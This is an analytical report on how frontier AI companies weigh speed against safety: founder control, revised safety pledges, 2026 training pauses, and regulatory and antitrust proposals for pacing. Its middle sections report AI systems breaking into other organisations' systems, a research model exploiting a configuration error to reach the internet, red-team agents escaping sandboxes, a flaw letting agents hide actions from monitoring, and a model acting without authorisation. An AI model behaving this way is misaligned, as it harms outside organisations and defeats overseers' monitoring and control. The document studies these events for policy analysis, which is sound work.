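Google and Meta develop frontier models inside ordinary corporations, whose directors have a duty to promote the company's value. A Delaware court reaffirmed this duty in 2024 when it dismissed a shareholder's claim that Meta's directors should consider how the company's conduct harms the wider economy, and so its shareholders' other investments. Directors can still spend money on safety, but they have to be able to justify it as good for the business in the long run.

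Through shares with extra votes, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Founder control therefore protects whatever the founders want, and it protects Anthropic's mission only as long as at least four of the company's founders remain committed to that mission.

Meta's case also shows that shareholders don't always oppose safety. For years the company resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle such concerns, The Straits Times reports. Investors with more power might have made it act sooner.

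Google made a promise in its 2004 prospectus, when its motto was "Don't be evil", but the words had no legal force. In 2011, American regulators charged Google with deceiving users about privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Google and Meta could find it easier to slow down in one respect, though, because both earn most of their money from advertising. A year without a new frontier model would hurt their AI business but leave most of their revenue intact. Anthropic's directors have more legal freedom to pause than Google's do, but the company gets almost all its revenue from AI and would have less money coming in during a pause.

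### Do founders protect the mission or escape accountability?

The case for founder control is that public shareholders would probably push for speed. Most of them bought shares hoping for growth, and funds that own a little of every large company have no particular knowledge of AI risk. Anthropic tells investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together and have stayed together since. They also have the loyalty of the people who build the models, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. If the founders agreed to stop a training run, probably nobody inside Anthropic could prevent it.

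The argument against such a structure is that nobody outside the company could make its founders stop scaling. The Irish Times quotes Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, as saying that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". Even sincere founders could fall into what Tan calls the saviour's trap, speeding up for the sake of safety because they trust themselves more than their rivals.

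The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each holds between 241 million and 245 million shares, including options, worth about $20 billion at the IPO price. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which would still leave each of them with about $4 billion, though Mint notes that the pledges aren't binding. Giving to charity doesn't entirely remove the incentive to want a higher share price, since a higher price means more to give. Anthropic has also set aside shares for public benefit, worth about $70 billion at the IPO price, and people who want to do as much good as possible with that money have an honest reason to hope the company grows.

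On balance, founder control protects against impatient investors better than OpenAI's structure did in 2023, but it gives the public almost no protection against the founders' mistakes. The trust exists to catch such mistakes, so it should not need the founders' consent to fill its fourth seat. If it could freely appoint and remove all four of its directors, the founders would keep their protection from the stock market, and the five trustees, who own no shares in the company, could replace a chief executive who was going too fast. They would still have to persuade Anthropic's staff to stay, which would be easier if they published their reasons at once.

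## What have the companies done when speed and caution conflicted?

Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's directors can slow their companies down. Since 2023, both companies have repeatedly had to decide whether safety was worth a loss of time, money or computing power. Until early 2026, they mostly chose speed or weakened an earlier promise. Since then, they have chosen caution more often, in several cases because something had already gone wrong.

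### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of compute. If OpenAI's capacity grew fivefold a year, like the world's total AI capacity, a fifth of the 2023 total would be 4 per cent of the total a year later and less than 1 per cent after two years. OpenAI also gave no schedule, so it could provide most of the compute at the end of the four years without breaking the promise.

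Even so, the team seems to have received much less than its share. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike both left that month, according to *Pretresi v OpenAI* in the Slovene magazine Monitor. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

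Safety research and products needed the same chips, so caution and growth were in direct conflict. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce its pledge, and the only visible penalties were bad publicity and the loss of researchers, including Leike, who went to Anthropic.

### Less time for testing

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, staff completed the main safety tests in about a week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already set, according to The Washington Post. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the schedule had been stressful for staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's new models. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made it more efficient.

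A shorter test can be as good as a longer one, because software can now run checks that once took experts weeks, and a model that differs little from the last one needs less study. But some dangerous abilities appear only when testers have time to try unusual approaches. The newspapers relied mainly on anonymous insiders, so outsiders can't tell how much the tests missed. If the Post's account is right, though, the launch date determined how long the tests could take, which left little room for a bad result to delay the launch.

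### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust the required safeguards if another frontier company releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

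There is some logic to this, because OpenAI achieves less by holding back a model that helps to make biological weapons if anyone can already download a similar one. But each company can reason the same way about the latest release, and a series of small adjustments can add up to a large increase in risk. OpenAI had promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safer rival, whereas the new clause covers what it may do when a rival is less safe.

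Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Since 2023, its scaling policy had committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Now the company will delay such models only while it thinks it has "a significant lead" over its rivals, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which relays a report by Axios.

Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. It also thought that no company could by itself meet some of the policy's strictest requirements, such as protecting a model from theft by a well-resourced government. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

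These are serious reasons, but the exception removes the commitment in a close race, when it would matter most. A company with a large lead loses little by pausing, but in a close race the leader has the strongest incentive to cut precautions, as Armstrong and colleagues' model shows.

Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky had defended revisions in general in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compared early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company tries out and improves. He wanted critics to worry less about missing justifications and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the open questions. That makes sense for technical details, such as which test best detects a dangerous skill. But a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when it would rather carry on.

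Not every revision has weakened a framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI started rewriting its own again in August 2026. Altman thinks the older frameworks focused too much on releasing finished models and wants the new rules to cover training as well, Free Press Journal reports. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman told the United Nations Security Council that developers should train a system only if they can make a strong case that people will stay in control of it, The Tribune reports. Rules for training could prevent dangers that a check before release would catch too late.

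### Releases that waited

In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's release of an open model, which anyone could download and run, to allow more safety tests. No known incident prompted the delay. In remarks that the Greek news site Liberal.gr's *OpenAI* took from TechCrunch, he explained that nobody can recall a model once its weights (its parameters) are public. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later. It was free to download, so the delay probably cost OpenAI little revenue.

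Anthropic seems to have given up more with its model Mythos, which it held back from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer. Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause in the same month the delay began, weakening its written commitments while showing unusual restraint.

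Holding back Mythos, its strongest model, for four months did not visibly hurt Anthropic's sales. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German analysis of the company's shares. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale.

### OpenAI's pauses

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed between July and September 2026 that their AI had broken into other organisations' systems. Several of the year's pauses followed such incidents.

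Immediately after its own incident in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on some research tasks that let them execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while engineers secured the training systems and expanded monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Smaller training runs and tests continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports, but the largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) dates that run's restart to 28 August. Six days later, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

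A security sprint at OpenAI also took engineers away from products. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during the sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

By the time of the next incident, OpenAI was under much more public pressure. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn responses from lawmakers in both parties, and Altman had endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman had also postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing until 2027, citing safety.

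Later in September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before resuming training.

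The pause therefore improved OpenAI's security, though outsiders know less about how complete the improvements were. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate review in which two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The eleven-day pause also gave OpenAI enough time to repair software but not to make much progress on alignment.

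On 28 September, during the pause, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, after its own researchers raised concerns about the model acting without authorisation. This is better evidence of caution than the training pauses, because OpenAI gave up a planned product after an internal warning and before the public had used it. But the decision came just after a security incident, when a careless release would have been especially embarrassing. OpenAI had also released a replacement, GPT-6.2, by late November.

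### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. It had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills, after disclosing security incidents of its own a month earlier.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also put general release of new frontier models on hold until it became better at detecting misuse.

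Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how Anthropic was using the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Before using major new training methods, it was also checking whether they would make models harder to monitor.

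Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original November date and that only Anthropic will decide when the work is finished. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, which said that it had chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month" and listed this among the risks to its business. Tech Trenches sees an attempt to present the delay to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership. But the prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay was real, because a company can face legal penalties for making false statements to investors.

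Even if Anthropic chose the dates of the staff transfers to suit itself, moving senior researchers to safety work leaves them less time to make models more capable. But part of their new work also protects the business. A thief who copied Anthropic's models would harm its investors as well as the public, so a company that cared only about profit might have done some of the same security work.

#### Two weeks before a model helps build the next

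Amodei also announced that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The rule exempts research on safety, alignment and security. Amodei calls it an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

Researchers can keep using the previous model during those 14 days, so the rule delays progress by much less than two weeks. If the new model would let them work 20 per cent faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take just under 12 days with the new one, so they lose a little over two days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose a week. At a 20 per cent speed-up, even the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay them by only 10 to 15 days.

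Anthropic therefore gives up little by following the rule now. It would give up more if new models greatly accelerated research, which is also when an uncontrolled cycle of self-improvement would be most dangerous. For now, the rule mainly gives Anthropic time to study each model before relying on it. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check which jobs use the new model.

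WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a three-month delay would have in 2025, and Anthropic can slow down considerably while still improving its models faster than it did then.

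### How rivals, customers and investors reacted

Google did not visibly slow down. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November, and Google claimed the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google had probably started training these models before the other companies paused, so the releases don't show that it sped up to take advantage of the pauses. But they gave customers new alternatives while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1.

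Anthropic also kept releasing products. Tech Trenches notes that the company launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares started trading and three weeks before Amodei announced the delay. Starting pretraining later won't affect customers until the next model would otherwise have been ready.

Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges had unsettled some of their startup customers. Albergotti (2026) argued in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that slowing down might suit the companies, because spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best way to win customers.

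There are signs that OpenAI lost ground in the autumn. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, barely higher than two months earlier and almost 20 per cent below its target for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The Journal attributed the shortfall to the lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2. These figures are uncertain, since Axios reported in September that annual revenue was already close to $70 billion. Revenue is also a rough guide to how many people use a company's models.

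Anthropic's shares rose despite its delay, gaining 15.9 per cent on 30 November to reach $106.45 and adding about $190 billion to the company's value. Other news also pushed up the price that day. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists the shares' addition to the global MSCI indexes, which forces many funds to buy them, as well as speculation about strong November sales and reports of a coming announcement on encryption.

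The shares were already moving sharply before the essay appeared, climbing about 24 per cent from a low on 25 November to the close on 27 November. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) describes how they had fallen below their IPO price and then recovered. Anyone who had read the prospectus also knew about the delay. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors reward caution, though it suggests that few of them expected the six-week delay to do lasting damage.

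### Was there a "real competitive cost"?

OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). In August it had written of "great cost and delays" to its research. Both companies have some reason to exaggerate, because a large sacrifice makes them look more principled and supports their argument for standards that bind everyone. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) says OpenAI wants such standards partly to protect more cautious companies from a disadvantage.

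The lost time mattered because, according to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Against a rival three months behind, OpenAI's two pauses, about 25 days in total, would use up over a quarter of its lead, and Anthropic's six weeks almost half. These are upper limits, because both companies continued other research and the August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training.

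It is harder to show that caution lost OpenAI customers. Its revenue stalled in the two months after it paused training and shelved GPT-6.1, so the timing fits. But an 11-day pause can't by itself explain a shortfall of roughly $12 billion a year. GPT-6.2 may have disappointed customers for reasons unrelated to safety. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 in October, it might have kept some customers, or lost more after an accident.

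Anthropic's delay is too recent to have reduced its revenue, which grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter. If growth continued at that rate but ran six weeks behind, revenue at any given date would be about 16 per cent lower than without the delay. That would be a large loss for a company with Anthropic's expenses, but it is also an upper limit, because Anthropic can keep improving and selling its existing models.

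Better evidence would include lost contracts, idle chips and the dates on which the companies had expected to finish their models. OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If it publishes often enough, outsiders may be able to see whether future pauses slow its progress.

### The cases side by side

| Date | What the company did | What came before it | Known cost |
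|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | OpenAI promised a safety team 20 per cent of its compute but reportedly delivered much less | Other teams wanted the same chips | Both team leaders resigned |
| 2024–25 | OpenAI cut testing time for some models, according to press reports | Planned launch dates | Unknown |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival released a risky model without them | Competition | None visible |
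| July 2025 | OpenAI delayed an open model | No known incident | Less than four weeks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause | Competition | Criticism |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic held back Mythos | No known incident | Part of a lead of several months, by its own account |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | Security incident | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run |
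| August 2026 | Anthropic paused riskier training environments | Security incidents | Several weeks of that training |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Security incident | 11 days |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Warnings from its researchers, soon after an incident | A planned release |
| November 2026 | Anthropic announced its pretraining delay, staff transfers and 14-day wait | Public pressure, but no specific incident by its account | At least six weeks |

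### Do missions restrain companies, or do accidents?

Anthropic is the best evidence that a mission can restrain a company. It held back Mythos before the summer's incidents, and it delayed its next model although its revised policy would have allowed it not to. In June it had offered to slow down only if rivals verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. By November it was slowing down without waiting for them. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 also fits this reading, because the company listened to its researchers' objections.

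A mission may affect decisions mainly through employees. Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of both companies no longer think their most capable internal models can be released safely (relayed by Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Companies that recruit people by promising to benefit humanity will find it harder to ignore their objections, especially since these employees could easily find work elsewhere.

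On the less flattering reading, companies hold back only after harm or when they have little to lose. OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's August pause all followed security incidents. OpenAI released its flagship within a week of restarting its largest run, and Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its listing, when it had already raised the money. Both companies also loosened the written promises that could have forced them to accept a larger loss. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi takes a position between the two readings. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances.

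Eleven cases from two companies can't settle the question, particularly when the companies supplied most of the information. The sample is also biased, because companies have good reason to announce that they delayed a model for safety but don't announce that they went ahead despite a warning. The public learns of those decisions only through leaks and resignations.

On this evidence, both companies will accept delays of weeks for safety, and Anthropic has accepted delays of months. That is more than companies scaling literally at all costs would do. But neither has knowingly let a rival take a lasting lead for the sake of safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but nothing it has done has tested that promise. Anthropic will face a smaller test in January if its safety work is unfinished and Google is ahead.

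A company can reasonably become more careful after an accident. Airlines and drug companies have learned much of what they know about safety that way, and Altman's case for gradual release depends on it. The method works as long as people survive the accidents and can correct the cause. It can't protect anyone from a system whose first serious failure is a catastrophe, and both companies say they might build such a system. To avoid that danger, a company would have to stop because of a warning alone, perhaps for much longer than six weeks.

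## Could rules let companies slow down without losing ground?

A company that stops because of a warning may lose customers to a rival that carries on. Rules could remove this disadvantage by slowing every company at once. For this to work, outsiders must be able to verify that companies are complying, and the rules must bind any company that would otherwise carry on.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September 2026 plan for pacing the frontier starts with embedded evaluators. They would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He considers embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress makes cheating easier supports his view.

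Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Such evaluators can check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts", as Amodei puts it in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But six people can follow only a small part of what a frontier company does, and the plan gives them no power to stop a training run. As long as the scheme is voluntary, a company that wants to race can refuse to let evaluators in.

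In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree to common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei wants them to start before any law passes, because legislation is slow. In the third step, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China, while keeping their controls on chip exports. The steps don't have to happen in that order.

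Employees of AI companies had raised the issue of the pace of development in an open letter in July, two months before Amodei's essay. Such a letter isn't binding, but companies can't easily ignore it, because OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they could reverse a board's decision by threatening to leave.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would apply to every frontier company in the United States. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describe its five principles:

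1. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future models.
5. The government could block the training or use of a model that passed set capability thresholds if safeguards had not improved to match.

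The first three principles mainly produce information, although a failed test could also stop a model. The fourth and fifth could limit pace directly.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction in check. As the previous section's figures showed, the wait slows a company only slightly unless new models greatly speed up research. A 60-day wait limits a chain of models, each helping to build the next, to six a year. A 90-day wait limits it to four, and the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted for itself limits it to 26.

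The rule limits the number of links but not the size of each improvement. If every model doubled the speed of research, four links would make research 16 times faster within a year, and six would make it 64 times faster. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that the waits were too short and that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". By this arithmetic, he is right unless an agency lengthens the wait, which Amodei's proposal allows, or the fifth principle stops a model outright.

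The wait is also hard to police. Inspectors would need records of which jobs a new model had worked on and would have to decide whether a project was exempt safety research or capability research. Embedded evaluators could do this if they had access to the records.

Zvi supports the first two principles but doubts they would have much effect. He can't see how to specify a risk report that companies couldn't easily game, and he notes that the major companies already test their models before release. The outline also leaves open how a regulator would decide that safeguards had improved enough, which is the hardest question about the fifth principle.

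Such a regulator would need skilled evaluators before it could use any of these powers. In June, OpenAI published a framework that would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of that framework, saying it "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

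### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI published its own plan hours after Amodei's. Under the plan, companies would agree on capability thresholds, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to be monitorability, meaning whether developers can reliably tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now do much of this monitoring by reading a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

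Pachocki had argued for such limits eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested that developers commit not to cross the first limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that monitor chains of thought. He warned that AI could produce an "avalanche" of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubted that safety research would keep up.

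Companies need a common measure of capability to set a threshold. Regulators have mostly used training compute, but a company that finds more efficient methods can build a stronger model with the same compute. OpenAI instead proposes using perplexity, alongside other tests.

### What perplexity can and can't measure

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. For each token in the text, the model assigns a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Over n tokens,

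log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

This is the same quantity as the loss in the Chinchilla law. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss, if the logarithms are natural. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model that scored about 0.76 started producing the company's groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. That uncertainty is a reason to set a limit before any model reaches that range. Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

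Scores from different companies aren't comparable, partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.99 per token on a passage of 100 tokens, for a total of 99. If another company's model has the same total but splits the passage into 125 tokens, its score is 0.79. The two models predict the passage equally well, yet their scores differ by as much as those of GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's recent models. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem.

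The choice of text also affects a model's loss, so Chinchilla's 1.94 can't be compared directly with GPT-3.5's 0.99, which OpenAI measured on a different kind of text, its own internal code. Outsiders don't have that code, so they can't check the scores. If OpenAI published it, other companies could train on it and improve their scores without building better models. A trusted outside body could avoid both problems by keeping a secret set of texts and testing every company's models on it.

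A harder problem is that perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, including those from longer reasoning. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress that came from reasoning models. A company that reached a perplexity limit today could stop improving pretraining and use its compute for reinforcement learning instead.

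Pachocki acknowledges these problems and adds that nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go. Near the minimum, a tiny improvement in the score could bring a large gain in capability, so regulators would need to measure the score very precisely when mistakes were most dangerous.

Perplexity could still be useful as one of several measures, especially for detecting a sudden acceleration in pretraining. It isn't ready to be used as a legal limit, and OpenAI's plan doesn't specify who would enforce one.

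### Why competitors can't simply agree

Companies could agree to slow down without legislation, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, which means companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. Agreements to restrict output usually belong to this group, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a coordinated pause as an agreement to restrict output.

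The risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead compares four versions proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause if a model fails a test | High |
| Each company contracts with the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but still risky |
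| A law requires companies to pause | None from complying with the law |

The features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In a closer precedent, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for colluding with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust fumes.

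Companies can still respond to each other without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm slows down because it can see that the other has, and Felstead notes that American courts have not treated such tacit coordination as a violation. Antitrust law therefore leaves room for mutual restraint but makes it hard to put into a binding contract.

To make agreements between companies legally safer, Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees many joint research projects a rule-of-reason review and can spare their members triple damages. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests an exception for temporary safety pauses that authorities can review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law. A similar law for AI would help companies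 warn each other of dangers, but would not let them agree on release dates.

Regulators could act faster by issuing guidelines on safety cooperation or by reviewing a specific plan in advance through the Justice Department's business review procedure. Neither would fully protect companies, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue.

AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning companies would use it to keep rivals out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, also thought existing law was sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the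 Justice Department's antitrust division, said that real safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

Kanter is probably right about sharing test methods or reporting incidents, but an agreement to delay products is much riskier. A law requiring the delay would remove that risk without giving competitors general permission to collude.

### What existing law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in Europe. It sets extra duties for models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

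Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed a European code of practice, in which they promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is closer to a rule for stopping development than anything in American law. But each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and can develop a model that meets them as fast as it likes.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate. The law makes a company's promises enforceable, but it lets the company change them if it publishes its reasons. The month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause. Zvi adds that Anthropic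 wrote a framework to comply with the law, separate from the one it treats as its real policy.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Anthropic's June proposal would go further than either state's law by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators, as Amodei explained. Illinois's law on frontier models doesn't cap the rate of progress either.

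The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company backing out of its commitments would be enough to endanger the public, InfoCom reports.

None of these measures limits the pace of AI development. They require companies to disclose, test for or manage risks, and a company that does all this can still release a much stronger model every month. The European power to withdraw a model could delay a particular product, but only after regulators find a serious problem.

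### Which proposals would bind a company that wants to race?

| Proposal | Could outsiders verify compliance? | Would it bind a company that wants to race? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | Largely, if they get full access | No, because it can refuse them |
| Agreement between companies | Yes, with embedded evaluators | Only if it joins, and courts might strike the agreement down |
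| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Partly, with records of how each model is used | Yes, within the country |
| Legal power to block training at set thresholds | Only if regulators can measure capabilities and judge safeguards | Yes, within the country |
| OpenAI's perplexity thresholds | Not yet | No, unless a government enforces them |
| International agreement | Partly, because large data centres are hard to hide | Only if its government enforces the agreement |

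Embedded evaluators can find out whether a company is secretly using a new model to build the next one, and a law that sets limits can make the company let them in and punish it for cheating. The two together would pass both tests for American companies, provided that the evaluators answered to the public and the companies couldn't dismiss them. No current law combines the two.

### Would rules protect the leading companies?

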